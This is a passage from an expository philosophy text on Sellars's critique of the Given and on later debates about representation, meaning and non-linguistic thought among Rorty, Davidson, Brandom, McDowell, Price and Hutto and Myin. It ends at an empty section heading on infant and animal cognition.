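On this thesis, babies and animals still have sensations, which nobody has to learn to have, and sensations of red still help to cause people to say "red" when they look at red things. But having a sensation of red is not being aware of it *as* red, *as* a sensation or *as* like yesterday's. O'Shea (2017), in *‘Psychological Nominalism’ and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, connects this with the principle that anyone who is directly aware of a thing of some fundamental kind is aware of it as being of that kind. Sellars in 1981 called this principle perhaps the most basic form of the Myth. A pain is a state of mind, but Sellars would deny that a baby in pain is therefore aware of a state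 of mind.

He also warns against a mistake that even critics of sense data make when they think about children (§30). We know that the child lives among coloured objects in space and time, so we imagine that she is dimly aware of them in those terms, as one of us would be "in a strange forest on a dark night". Teaching her to speak would then mean helping her pick out the trees and name them. Wittgenstein had made a similar complaint about Augustine, and Sellars calls theories that make this mistake "Augustinian". C. I. Lewis had said that nobody can describe the given without interpreting it, but Sellars holds that there was no initial awareness of anything as such to interpret.

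### How a first concept is possible

If a child cannot notice that things are green until she has the concept of green, it is hard to see how she could acquire it. Sellars holds that noticing cannot explain how she acquires it, because being able to notice a sort of thing already amounts to having the concept of it (§45). John's case makes the problem worse, because if the concept of green involves knowing about daylight and lamps, nobody can have it without having many other concepts too (§19).

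Sellars answers that the child begins with habits, which she can acquire one at a time. Adults encourage her to say "green" when she is looking at grass and discourage her when she is looking at the sky. Her sensations help produce the right response, but she need not be aware of anything as green for the training to work. At this stage she is rather like a thermometer, which responds reliably to temperature without knowing anything about it. For her words to express knowledge, she must also recognise that they have some authority, which means knowing that when she says "This is green" in good light, something green is probably there (§35).

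This seems to lead to a vicious regress. To know that her reports are reliable, she would have to have observed green things before, and to have observed them she would already have had to know that her reports were reliable. Sellars replies that she only needs to remember those occasions now, and need not have known at the time what she was seeing (§37). Learning a foreign language can similarly give someone new knowledge of a past event. A traveller in Lisbon might remember the sound of a station announcement and realise years later, after learning Portuguese, that it meant the train was late.

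This reply rests on Sellars's view that when we say somebody knows something, we are placing an episode in that person in "the logical space of reasons" (§36), where people justify what they say, rather than describing the episode. Reports about what people see support general beliefs, and are in turn supported by general beliefs about when to trust them. Sellars thinks that knowledge is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once" (§38), and that it does not need a self-supporting foundation.

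A child can obey the rule "Say 'green' when you see something green" only if she can already tell that something is green (§§33–34). To keep rules for the use of "green" from bringing back the Given, Sellars points out that not every "ought" tells someone what to do. Nadia's clock ought to show six at six o'clock, but the clock follows no instructions, and Nadia must do something if it shows the wrong time. In the same way, children ought to come to say "green" in the presence of green things, and the adults who train them act on this "ought". O'Shea describes these as social "ought-to-be" norms, which a community's members maintain in one another's speech.

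Fodor's defenders would repeat that such training works only on a child who already responds to what green things share. Sellars can agree, and call that response a habit together with a sensation. But in the 1956 essay he also denies that a creature that sorts green things from blue ones, and can make mistakes in sorting them, is already aware of them as green in some way. This denial is the least well supported part of his view.

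### The myth of Jones

Sellars tells a myth of his own to answer the objection that thoughts seem to be a better case for the Given than colours. Nobody had to tell Nadia that she was thinking about Tomas, so we might naturally suppose that she got the concept of a thought by having thoughts and noticing them. In the myth, prehistoric people speak what Sellars calls a Rylean language (§48), after Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who explained most talk about the mind as talk about how people behave or would behave. These people can describe public objects, reason logically about them and say what would happen if things were different. They can also discuss one another's speech, and say that a remark means that it is raining, or that it is false (§49). But they have no concept of a thought or a sensation.

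These people notice that their neighbours often behave intelligently while saying nothing. A hungry man who says "Here is something to eat" and then eats is easy to understand, but another man eats in silence. A genius named Jones proposes that both men's behaviour results from inner episodes, and that when people speak, their speech is the last stage of a process that begins with such episodes (§56). He models these episodes on speech, much as physicists model the molecules of a gas on small moving bodies such as billiard balls. Physicists don't suppose that molecules are like billiard balls in every way, and Jones likewise explains that inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound. But because people's remarks are about things, he takes the inner episodes to be about things too, and he calls them thoughts.

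At first, Jones's neighbours use the theory only to explain behaviour. Tom watches Dick and infers that Dick is thinking about food, and Dick infers the same thing from the same behaviour. Jones then trains Dick to report his thoughts. When Dick says "I am thinking that it is raining", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports the statement and frowns if it does not (§59). In time Dick can say what he is thinking without first observing his own behaviour. He now has a kind of access to his thoughts that Tom lacks, but he reports them with a concept that people first used to explain one another's behaviour.

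Jones then does something similar for sensations (§§60–62). To explain why people sometimes seem to see red triangles that are not there, he posits states he calls impressions, modelled on small red and triangular replicas inside the perceiver. He again limits the comparison. An impression is neither red nor triangular, but impressions resemble and differ from one another in a pattern that matches the colours and shapes of things. His neighbours learn to report impressions too. Sellars thinks people could learn in this way to talk about the part of John's experience that was left over once the claim was taken away.

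Sellars does not need this to have happened. As *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* explains, he needs only a coherent alternative to the view that people get their concepts of mental states directly from having them. The same source lists the main objections. Ausonio Marras thought the story incoherent, while Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett thought it too implausible to take seriously, because people who can discuss what their remarks mean would surely have some idea of thought. This second objection has some force. Jones's ancestors could say that a man's statement was false, but they would struggle to tell a liar from someone who was mistaken. Their grasp of what people say would be thin, though it is not obvious that they would have none at all. The story also inspired psychologists who suggest that young children understand other people by acquiring something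 like a theory.

### Chisholm on which comes first

In Jones's theory, thoughts cause speech, so they come first in what Sellars elsewhere calls the order of being. But people understand what it is for a remark to be about something before they understand what it is for a thought to be about something, so speech comes first in the order of knowing. Similarly, molecules were striking the walls of containers long before anyone thought of them, but people understood pressure first and used the idea of molecules to explain it.

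Chisholm defended the opposite view in letters that he and Sellars published in 1957. He argued that thoughts would still be about things without language, though they might be cruder, and that words are about things only because people have thoughts. On his view, if the wind scratched "Tomas is late" in the sand on an empty planet, the marks would not be about Tomas.

Sellars had already answered part of this in the essay. He accepts that thoughts explain why people say what they do, but denies that we must therefore explain the meaning of what they say in terms of what their thoughts are about. His reason is that we apply words such as "means" and "about" to speech first, and they are part of the model from which Jones builds his theory (§58). This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that we could not understand meaning in speech without already understanding thought, but a weaker reply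 to Chisholm, who was asking what makes it true that a noise means something, not how people acquired the word "means".

The myth doesn't refute Chisholm's claim about creatures without language either. Jones's neighbours were thinking before he proposed his theory, just as gases contained molecules before there were physicists. But they could already talk, and Sellars says only that the theory is compatible with the idea that people acquire the ability to think as they learn to speak. To show that words do not get their aboutness from thoughts, he needs an account of meaning that does not begin with thoughts.

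### Meaning as a job that words do

When we say that the Portuguese word "atrasado" means late, Sellars thinks we tell English speakers that it plays the same part in Portuguese as "late" plays in English. He thinks grammar creates the illusion that we are describing a relation between the word and something else, perhaps a quality of lateness, much as "Cowley adjoins Oxford" describes a relation between two places (§31). The same account works for the German word "und", which means "and", and few people would look for an object that "and" stands for.

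Sellars later invented a notation for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains, putting dots around a word forms a common noun that applies to every expression, in any language, with a relevantly similar function. So

"atrasado", in Portuguese, means late

becomes

"atrasado"s, in Portuguese, are •late•s.

When we call a piece of carved wood a bishop, we are saying how people may move it, not that it stands for a clergyman. Calling a word a •late• likewise describes its function. How we use the notation depends on which similarities in function we count as relevant. "Late" has the functions of both *en retard* and *tard* in French, so we would have to say which one we meant. In Sellars's view, thoughts can be •late•s too, because Jones's inner episodes have functions like those of words.

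Sellars distinguished three kinds of move that make up a word's function. John, in his shop, makes all three with the word "green". He looks at a tie in daylight and says "This is green", moving from perception into language. He concludes that the tie is coloured and not red, which are moves within language. When a customer asks for something green, he says "I'll get you the green one" and fetches it, moving from language into action. Anyone who used the word in only one of these ways would be using it very differently from John. A parrot that squawked "green" at green ties would make something like the first move, but it would not be ruling out that the ties were red.

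John needs no extra rule of logic to infer "coloured" from "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars thought that such inferences, like the one from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet", are good in their own right and largely determine what a word means. This makes it harder to say when two people mean the same thing, since they may draw different conclusions from the same remark. Someone in a town with covered streets would not infer from "It is raining" that the street will be wet, but she seems to mean the same by "rain" as everyone else.

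Sellars also has a reply to the worry that he has simply replaced mysterious meanings with mysterious rules. O'Shea points to "Empiricism and Abstract Entities", a paper from the same period, which treats psychological nominalism as a thesis about causes. There Sellars says that scientists could in principle describe and explain everything people do with words without using terms such as "means" or "ought". Their explanation would not establish which uses were correct, because calling a use correct does not describe its causes. But it would leave nothing for a relation between minds and abstract objects to explain. O'Shea doubts that Sellars ever fully worked out how the causal account fits together with an account of correctness.

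### Picturing

Sellars treats meaning as a matter of function, and he denies that "refers" names a relation between words and things. To say what a word refers to is, again, to classify its function. But O'Shea, in *On Sellars's Analytic-Kantian Conception of Categories as Classifying Conceptual Roles*, stresses that Sellars also connected language with the world, because he thought words used to describe the world must stand in causal and spatial relations to the things they describe. Sellars called the most important of these relations picturing.

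Suppose a harbour master writes down the name of each ship as it arrives, so that the order of the names on the page matches the order in which the ships came in. The inked names and the ships are all physical objects, and the match between the two orders is a natural fact that someone could discover without knowing that the marks were names. Sellars thought that people's simplest factual statements, taken together, must form a rough map of their surroundings in this way. The map can be more or less accurate, and he thought that one task of science was to improve it.

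The order of the names may also match many other things, such as the order of the hills along the coast. The list pictures the ships because their arrivals regularly led the harbour master to write their names, as he had learned he ought to. So although picturing is a natural relation, it depends on habits that people maintain by correcting one another. O'Shea finds in this part of Sellars's work an often overlooked causal theory of how language represents the world. This theory brings Sellars closer to Dretske and Millikan than his remarks about meaning suggest. It also makes it less clear that he was right to deny that reference is a relation, since the connection between a name and a ship explains much of what people expect reference to explain.

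### Bees and maps

In 1956 Sellars said that all awareness was linguistic. By 1981, in "Mental Events", he had changed his mind, or at least his wording. In passages that O'Shea quotes, he says that an organism represents things if its dispositions enable it to construct a map of itself in its environment and to locate its own behaviour on the map. Natural selection can produce such systems, as it has in bees. A bee that flies back to a patch of flowers seems to have some sort of map of its surroundings, though it has no language. Human beings are probably born with a primitive system of this kind. Sellars now finds it "perfectly intelligible" that a creature should have an innate ability to be aware of something as something.

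O'Shea regards this as a strength of the theory. A word has its meaning because of its place in a system of correct and incorrect uses, and a state of the bee represents flowers because of its place in a system that evolved to guide the bee. Neither explanation requires a special relation between the mind and its object. Biological function explains what the bee's states represent, as rules explain what words mean, and it has the same role in Millikan's theory.

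But this is a considerable concession, because if the bee can be aware of something as something, not all such awareness depends on language, and the sweeping statement of 1956 is false as it stands. Sellars can still claim that only a creature with language can be aware of things as John is, able to give reasons for what it says and to withdraw a claim when the light is bad. This is one of the weaker claims about how thought depends on language, and it is much more plausible. The concession also removes much of the difficulty about first concepts, because a child who starts with a map of her surroundings has more to build on than sensations and habits.

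### What Sellars would ask of a machine

To use "green" as John does, a system would have to apply the word to green things it detects, draw the right conclusions and act on them. A text-only language model makes only moves within language. It can respond when someone types that a tie is green, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts responses to other people's words as moves within language, so this would not be a move from perception into language. A camera and a mechanical arm might let it make the missing moves.

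Even then, a system that labelled ties accurately would be no better off than the thermometer unless it also knew that its reports were reliable in daylight but not under certain lamps, and could withhold the report "This is green" for that reason. It is less clear that the system would need sensations. Sellars thought that sensations help to cause people's reports about colour, but not that they give the word "green" its meaning, so another kind of detector might play the same causal role. Being made of electronic parts would not count against the system either, since Jones's theory describes what thoughts do and leaves open what they are made of.

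## Brandom, Rorty, Price and the dispute over representation

Sellars rejected the Given but kept picturing, a natural relation between people's simplest statements and the things around them. The American philosopher Richard Rorty admired the rest of Sellars's work but thought picturing should be rejected too. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) he argued that we explain nothing about knowledge by saying that thoughts or sentences represent the world accurately. That left the question of how Nadia's belief can be about Tomas. Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom answered it by starting from what speakers do with one another, and Huw Price argued that the word "represent" covers two quite different things.

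### Rorty on causes and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) traces Rorty's criticism to the metaphors behind the traditional problems of philosophy. In the chief metaphor, the mind is a mirror, and people know the world when its reflections are accurate. On Rorty's reading, Locke thought of perception as objects making dents in a soft tablet, and hoped that an account of how the dents arise would show which beliefs to trust. But a dent is not a reason to believe anything. When Nadia looks up, light from the clock acts on her eyes and brain, and she comes to believe that it is twenty past six. Asked why, she can say that the clock shows twenty past and keeps good time, and both answers are further beliefs. The light caused her belief, but she can't cite it as a reason without having a belief about it.

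Rorty added Quine's point that experience bears on a person's beliefs together, not one at a time. If the clock disagreed with Nadia's phone, she could doubt either, so no single belief has its own piece of the world to match. Rorty concluded that people justify a belief by showing that it fits with what they and their listeners already accept. Calling a belief an accurate representation is then "an automatic and empty compliment" to a belief that works. Suppose astronomers predict an eclipse correctly, and someone explains their success by saying that their theory represents the heavens accurately. On Rorty's view, this adds nothing to the theory's account of how the moon moves.

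Maps make this harder to accept. A visitor to Lisbon whose map shows the station by the river will find it sooner than one whose map shows it on a hill, and the accuracy of the first map seems to explain why. Rorty could reply that the first visitor finds it sooner simply because the map puts the station by the river and the station is by the river. That works for one visitor, but to explain why people with better maps generally arrive sooner, we need a word for what the better maps have in common, and "accurate" is the obvious one.

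Rorty's argument also has a gap. He shows that a cause is not by itself a justification, but the causes of a belief might still help fix its content, as Dretske and Fodor thought. He can rule this out only by assuming that a belief's content depends on how people justify it. Sellars had argued for something like this assumption, and Brandom later developed it in detail.

Most critics have attacked Rorty's views on truth. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, an essay on Rorty's book of the same name, Tartaglia argues that Rorty ends up denying objective truth because people can redescribe the world endlessly, and that this undermines his own strategy. If Locke confused causes with reasons, for example, that seems to be a fact about Locke that redescribing him would not change. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books grants that nobody can think about the world without describing it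 in some way, but replies that what the world is like can still control which descriptions succeed. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, quoted in Voparil (2026), objected that if truth is only what counts as justified for us, nobody has a reason to seek agreement outside her own group. Rorty answered that "true" also has a cautionary use. Someone who says that a belief is justified but perhaps not true is warning that a better-informed audience might reject it.

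Rorty accepted Sellars's claim that awareness of facts depends on language, but he held that babies react to things and feel pain before they can speak. In his view, learning to speak admits them to a community whose members ask one another for reasons, rather than lighting up something inside them. He thought people credit babies with feelings partly because babies look and sound like future speakers. He remarked that pigs do better than koalas on intelligence tests, but people slaughter pigs and form societies to protect koalas because a pig's face is the wrong shape for conversation.

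### Davidson and the dog at the wrong tree

Davidson agreed that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, but he also wanted to say what makes a state a belief in the first place. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the argument of Davidson's paper "Rational Animals" (1982) in three premises:

1. All beliefs, hopes, fears and other such attitudes require a background of beliefs.
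2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs, and no hopes or fears that something is so. Davidson tests this claim against a story from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog does not see the swerve, runs to the oak and paws at the trunk, barking into the branches. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

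But suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time. Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. We could settle a question like this about Nadia by asking her, but nothing the dog does seems to settle it. Davidson also rejects the suggestion that the dog simply has a belief about that tree, however one describes it. He replies that a creature can have a belief about a tree only if it believes a good deal about trees, such as that they grow, need water and have leaves or needles. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but if the creature had none of them, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. Davidson does not want people to stop explaining what dogs do by their beliefs, since they have no better explanation. He points out that someone ignorant of engineering might also explain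 a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to hit the aeroplane.

*Donald Davidson*, a guide to the paper, presents it as a defence of Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it but not to beat it tomorrow. The remark is convincing about tomorrow, but it does not support the claim that the dog expects nothing. As with the frog, English sentences draw finer distinctions than the animal does. But the dog at the oak is wrong however we describe its expectation, because the cat is up the maple.

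The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which Davidson defends by considering surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson says that to be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, so he must have a belief about a belief and know that beliefs can be false. Davidson also holds that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of surprise. Many readers disagree with him here. A dog that finds no cat in the oak may stop barking and search the garden, and it seems to have changed its mind without thinking about its own beliefs. The fact that a belief can be wrong does not imply that the believer must understand that it can be wrong.

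The third premise rests on a comparison with surveying. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a tower but not its distance. A surveyor can calculate the distance by measuring the angle to the tower from each end of a baseline of known length. Davidson thought that the idea of an objective world needs a second point of view in a similar way. A child and her mother both react to a clock, and each also reacts to the other's reactions. When the child says "clock" and her mother does not, it becomes possible to think that one of them is wrong about something they share. Ludwig notes that Davidson first used triangulation as an analogy, and an analogy does not rule out other ways of acquiring the idea of error.

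*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that Davidson also relied on triangulation to pick out the cause that a belief is about. But when a child and her mother look at a clock, the clock, its white face and the near half of its case all affect them both, so several causes remain candidates. Davidson came to accept that two creatures need language to narrow the choice, and that triangulation without language, which many animals can do, is not enough for thought. He therefore describes how thought, speech and a shared world depend on one another, rather than explaining thought in terms of something simpler.

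### Brandom's parrot

Brandom, who studied under Rorty, tried to say exactly what a speaker must be able to do. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, he compares three things that respond reliably to their surroundings. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees, a trained parrot says "That's red" when it sees something red, and a piece of iron rusts in the wet. Each sorts its surroundings into kinds, in a sense, yet the iron has no concept of wetness. Brandom thinks it is uninformative to say that a human observer differs because she is aware of what she reports, unless someone explains that awareness. Cats are also aware in the sense that they are awake and feel things. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom calls this sentience and distinguishes it from sapience, which is understanding.

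Brandom explains what the parrot lacks using Sellars's idea that a concept is a role in giving and asking for reasons. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". A person who understands "red" can tell good inferences of this kind from bad ones, even if she cannot state a rule for them. So nobody can have just one concept, which Brandom compares to the sound of one hand clapping. A language could not consist entirely of reports of what its speakers see, because a report counts as a claim only if something follows from it.

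Most theories of meaning begin with what words stand for, use this to say when sentences are true, and then count an inference as good if it preserves truth. Brandom starts with inference instead, and sees the German logician Gottlob Frege as a predecessor. In 1879 Frege compared the active sentence saying that the Greeks beat the Persians at Plataea with its passive counterpart. He held that the two have the same conceptual content because the same conclusions follow from each when it is combined with the same other premises.

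The inferences that matter here are mostly not logical ones. From "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" we may infer "Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh", and from "Lightning is seen now" we may infer that thunder will be heard soon. Following Sellars, Brandom calls such inferences material, meaning that they are good because of what words like "west" and "lightning" mean. Even if we add a hidden premise such as "if lightning, then thunder", a person still has to know how to draw a conclusion from it, and explaining how in another premise repeats the difficulty, as with Wittgenstein's interpretations of rules. Brandom therefore defines logical inference in terms of material inference. An inference is good because of its form if it is materially good and stays good whatever we put in place of the non-logical words. "Tomas is late and Inès is cross, so Tomas is late" stays good if we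 consistently replace any words except "and" and "so". The inference about Pittsburgh fails this test, because it no longer holds if we replace "west" with "south".

### Keeping score

According to Brandom (2018), a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can always ask whether she is entitled to it. Understanding her means knowing what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom compared conversation to a game in which each player keeps score on everyone, herself included. A speaker is normally treated as entitled to a claim until someone challenges it. She can then defend it by giving reasons, by referring the challenger to whoever told her, or by relying on her record as an observer.

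Suppose Nadia's flatmate Inès is in the room at twenty past six. Inès knows that Lisbon is an hour behind Paris, but she doesn't know when Tomas promised to ring.

| Move | Nadia's score | Inès's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nadia claims that Tomas is late. | Nadia is committed to this and entitled to it. | Nadia is committed to this, and so to his not being on time. She is entitled to it until someone objects. |
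| 2. Inès objects that Tomas is never late. | Inès is committed to his not being late now. Nadia owes her a reason. | Inès is entitled to her claim because she has known him for years. Nadia has lost her entitlement for the moment. |
| 3. Nadia says that he promised to ring at six and that it is twenty past. | Nadia is entitled to both claims, and through them to his being late. Inès is no longer entitled to her objection. | Nadia is entitled to both claims, but not to his being late, because Tomas may have meant six in Lisbon. |
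| 4. Inès says that Lisbon is an hour behind, and finds the message in which Tomas wrote "six my time". | Inès is entitled to this, and Nadia accepts it. Nadia now has incompatible commitments, that he is late and that he is not due until seven. | Nadia is still committed to his being late and still not entitled to it. |
| 5. Nadia withdraws her first claim and says that he is due at seven. | Both are committed and entitled to his being due at seven. Neither is committed to his being late. | The same. |

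Neither woman uses the word "commitment", and nobody keeps an official score. After the third move, their scores differ on what Nadia has shown, because each judges the inference by her own beliefs about clocks. Nadia never withdraws her claims about the promise and the time, which were correct but did not support what she inferred from them.

### Saying what a claim is about

Brandom uses these differences between scores to explain what people mean when they say a thought is *of* or *about* something. Suppose Inès knows that Tomas writes the newspaper column, and Nadia does not. After the first move, Inès could report that Nadia believes that Tomas is late, using words Nadia would accept. Or she could report that Nadia believes, of the columnist, that he is late. Nadia would reject "the columnist is late", but in this report Inès is restating Nadia's claim in her own terms, and Inès takes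 responsibility for the claim that Tomas is the columnist. The newspaper's editor, who has never heard of Tomas, can act on the second report but not on the first. Brandom holds that people talk about what a claim represents so that someone with different beliefs can use it.

Brandom also finds the source of objectivity in scorekeeping. When Inès keeps score on Nadia, she uses her own commitments to distinguish what Nadia takes to be so from what is so, and Nadia does the same with Inès. Everyone must make this distinction to keep score, but nobody's view, including the whole community's, is guaranteed to match what is so. Brandom's notion of error therefore does not depend on how many people agree.

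This account explains well what reports with "of" do, but it is less clear whether it explains how Nadia's thought came to be about Tomas. Inès can restate the claim only because she already has a commitment about Tomas, and an editor can use the restatement only because he has one too. Chisholm would say that each of these commitments needed an object before anyone could report it. Brandom answers that each commitment depends on others, and that players also respond to things they see and act on what they conclude. Tomas himself therefore comes into the game when Inès recognises his voice and passes Nadia the phone.

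### Brown cows and beaten trespassers

Fodor and the American philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that meaning could not be inferential role, because meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not. A person who understands "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow", so the meaning of the phrase must depend on the meanings of its words and how they combine. But a person who thinks that brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from "brown cow" but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. The phrase then has an inferential role that the roles of its words do not determine.

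Brandom cannot easily reply that only some inferences belong to a word's meaning and that the danger of brown cows is a mere opinion about cattle. He counts the inference from lightning to thunder as part of what "lightning" means, even though it depends on a fact about weather. His answer in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) is a logic in which the content of a sentence is the set of claims incompatible with it. The content of a compound sentence can depend on more than the contents of its parts, yet someone who knows every incompatibility among the simpler sentences can work out those of the compound. A language could therefore be learnable without being compositional in Fodor and Lepore's sense. The logic handles words such as "not", "and" and "necessarily", but it does not show how someone gets from "brown" and "cow" to "brown cow".

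Other critics think that norms cannot explain minds because norms presuppose minds. To treat Nadia as committed, Inès must apparently think that Nadia is committed, so the explanation already assumes thoughts. Brandom replies that people can treat someone as bound by a norm without having a thought with that content. He imagines a community in which people must show a leaf to enter a certain hut, and the others use sticks to beat anyone who enters without one. But the beatings enforce a rule only if they are punishment *for* entering without a leaf. If the others merely tend to hit people near huts, they are not enforcing a rule. Brandom accepts this. He says that punishing can itself be correct or incorrect, so we never reach a level free of norms, and he does not offer to derive norms from physical facts about the beatings. This will disappoint anyone who wanted to know how aboutness arises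 in a world of physical things.

Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. In *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, Laurier argues that the comparison fails and that commitment, the theory's central notion, may not be normative at all. He proposes that inferential relations hold between entitlements and people's *acknowledgements* of commitments. This might repair the theory, but acknowledging something looks much more like a state of mind than owing something does, so the repair makes the first objection harder to answer.

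### McDowell's complaint about friction

John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at Pittsburgh, accepted most of what Sellars said against the Given but thought that Davidson and Rorty had drawn the wrong lesson from it. If the world only causes beliefs, and only a belief can support another belief, then reasoning never reaches beyond beliefs. In *Mind and World* (1994) he called this "frictionless spinning in a void". His concern was how thoughts can be about the world, true or false, rather than how people can be certain of anything. He thought this would be a mystery unless the world itself could count for or against what Nadia thinks. Returning to the Given would not help, because if something merely strikes her and leaves her with a belief, she has an excuse for holding it but no justification.

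McDowell avoids this problem by denying that experience is a mere impact. When Nadia looks up, she sees *that* the clock shows twenty past six. She does not choose to see this, but seeing it already involves her concepts, so what she sees can be a reason. Her experience is still not a belief, because she can refuse to believe what she seems to see. In a well-known illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

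People see far more shades of blue than they have words for, and the British philosopher Gareth Evans concluded from such facts that perception makes finer distinctions than concepts do. McDowell answered that someone can think of a colour as "*that* shade" while she sees it, and remember it at least briefly. By 2008 he no longer held that an experience has the form of a claim, or that it must include everything a person recognises by having it. He now held that what she sees must be in a form she could turn into a claim. This brings him close to Husserl, who thought that a judgement takes over what perception has already presented.

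Dogs pose a problem for McDowell because they have no concepts in his demanding sense. On his view, a dog and its owner watching the same cat therefore cannot see it in the same way. McDowell says that animals are sensitive to their surroundings, but that growing up into a language transforms human perception instead of adding something to it. Many philosophers find this implausible, since the eyes and much of the brain work similarly in humans and other animals. Vision scientists can also use the same theory of size constancy for both.

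It is also questionable whether McDowell's opponents lack friction. Brandom can point to people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex very reliably without knowing how they do it. Listeners who know the sorters are reliable can treat their reports as well supported. The chicks affect what people may claim, but only through what listeners believe about the sorters, and McDowell objects to exactly this restriction. Lynch (2017) points out in *Triangular Normativity?* that McDowell rejects Davidson's causal account because it leaves out the norms that belong to belief, but never considers whether triangulation could supply them. If it does, the norms come from the other person and the friction is at least partly social.

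### Price's two notions of representation

Huw Price thinks that much of this quarrel comes from using the word "representation" for two different things. A state is an *e-representation*, with "e" for "environment", if it correlates with some feature of its surroundings, as a fuel gauge does with the level in the tank. It is an *i-representation* if it has a certain position in a network of inferences or functions. Price recommends treating the two as distinct, without trying to fit both into one theory or ranking one above the other. Some state of Nadia's visual system tracks the angle of the clock's hands, so that state is an e-representation. Her claim that Tomas is late is an i-representation, because it rules out his being on time and supports her being cross with him.

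Price rejects the assumption that every meaningful statement must match something in the world, as a child matches stickers to outlines in a book. Philosophers who accept it have to look for whatever matches "he will probably ring" and "it was wrong to break the promise". Price thinks these are genuine claims with inferential roles, and that we should ask what people use them for. People who have to act without knowing the future need to express degrees of confidence, and talk of probability lets them do so. No object called a probability has to cause that talk. Anti-representationalism is the general refusal to explain meaning in terms of what words stand for. Rorty was also an anti-representationalist, but he thought that little would remain of representation once philosophers stopped picturing the mind as a mirror of nature. Price accepts that some representations track the environment,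 and leaves scientists to study how they do so.

Price also disagrees with Rorty about truth. In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003) he imagines speakers who follow only two norms: to say what they believe, and to believe only what they have grounds for. If Nadia said that Tomas was late and Inès said that he wasn't, both might be sincere and have good grounds. Neither would then be at fault, and they could leave it there, like two diners who order different dishes. Price argues that real conversation has a third norm: when two people disagree, one of them must be mistaken, however good her grounds. This norm creates friction between speakers, whereas McDowell wanted friction between thought and the world. It gives speakers who disagree a reason to go on talking, and so answers Habermas without requiring that sentences mirror facts.

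Simon Blackburn agrees with Price about probability and morals but doubts that Price's account applies to everything. We can explain why people talk about what is right without mentioning moral objects, but we can hardly explain why they talk about clocks without mentioning clocks. Price replies that mentioning clocks in the explanation shows only that people track them, not that tracking gives the word its content. This keeps tracking and content separate, but for words like "clock" the two seem more closely connected than he allows. If people had applied "clock" to barometers all along and drawn their conclusions accordingly, it would be hard to claim that the word still meant clocks.

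### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), also separate tracking from content, but they apply the separation to minds without language. They deny that basic perception has any content, whereas McDowell held that human experience must involve concepts to count as a reason. The number of rings in a tree matches its age, but the rings cannot be true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that the same holds for any state that merely correlates with something, and that nobody has explained how to get from correlation to content. They call this the hard problem of content.

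They do not conclude that a frog has no mind. Natural selection has tuned its responses to flies, so its behaviour is aimed at flies in a way that a falling stone is not aimed at the ground. They keep this part of Millikan's theory but drop the claim that the frog's state means that food is there. When the frog snaps at a bee, its response fails much as a heart fails when it stops pumping, without being mistaken about anything. Content, which has conditions for being true or false, arises only when people take part in shared practices of making and correcting claims.

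Unlike the heart, the frog responds successfully only if there is food in front of it, and that looks very much like a condition for the response to be right. If content requires more, such as presenting the food *as* food, Hutto and Myin are correct about the frog, and their remaining disagreement with Millikan is partly about the word "content". Their disagreement with Burge is deeper. He holds that scientists cannot explain an illusion of size without attributing to the animal a representation of a size that the thing does not have. Hutto and Myin must say that such attributions usefully describe the process, but that the representation is not part of it.

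They also need to explain how content begins. A child without any contentful states has to join a practice of making claims, and adults can correct her only if she can respond to correction. Hutto and Myin appeal to imitation, shared attention and a readiness to conform, none of which they think requires content. This resembles Sellars's story about habits, and it would be easier to believe if we could say when a child who conforms starts to mean something.

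### What each would require of a thinker

By Hutto and Myin's standard, Malcolm's dog is directed at the cat but has no thought that could be false. Price could say that the dog tracks cats but doubt that its states have the inferential role of claims. Davidson would require more than good tracking or clever searching. The dog would have to interpret someone else's words about the tree and know that either it or the speaker might be wrong.

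Rorty asks the least of creatures that use words, since he thinks it enough that others accept them as partners in giving reasons. Brandom requires them to keep score on others and have others keep score on them, which means accepting consequences they had not foreseen and withdrawing claims they can't defend. He doesn't say what they must be made of, and whether a machine could do this is a later question. On his theory, a speaker could discuss colours without seeing any, as long as some others in the community could report them. For McDowell, keeping score is not enough, because the speaker's own perceptions must be able to give her reasons. Davidson's position is between Brandom's and McDowell's, since he doesn't require the speaker to have experiences of McDowell's kind but does require that she and another speaker both respond to the same object, such as a clock.

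## Thinking without language in infants, animals and people with aphasia

Malcolm's dog could not say what it expected to find in the oak. To learn what creatures without speech expect, psychologists time how long infants look at things and watch where animals search. The most useful experiments involve things that are out of sight, because an animal that reacts to a cat in front of it may only be responding to the light that reaches its eyes.

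### Hidden boxes and tight fits

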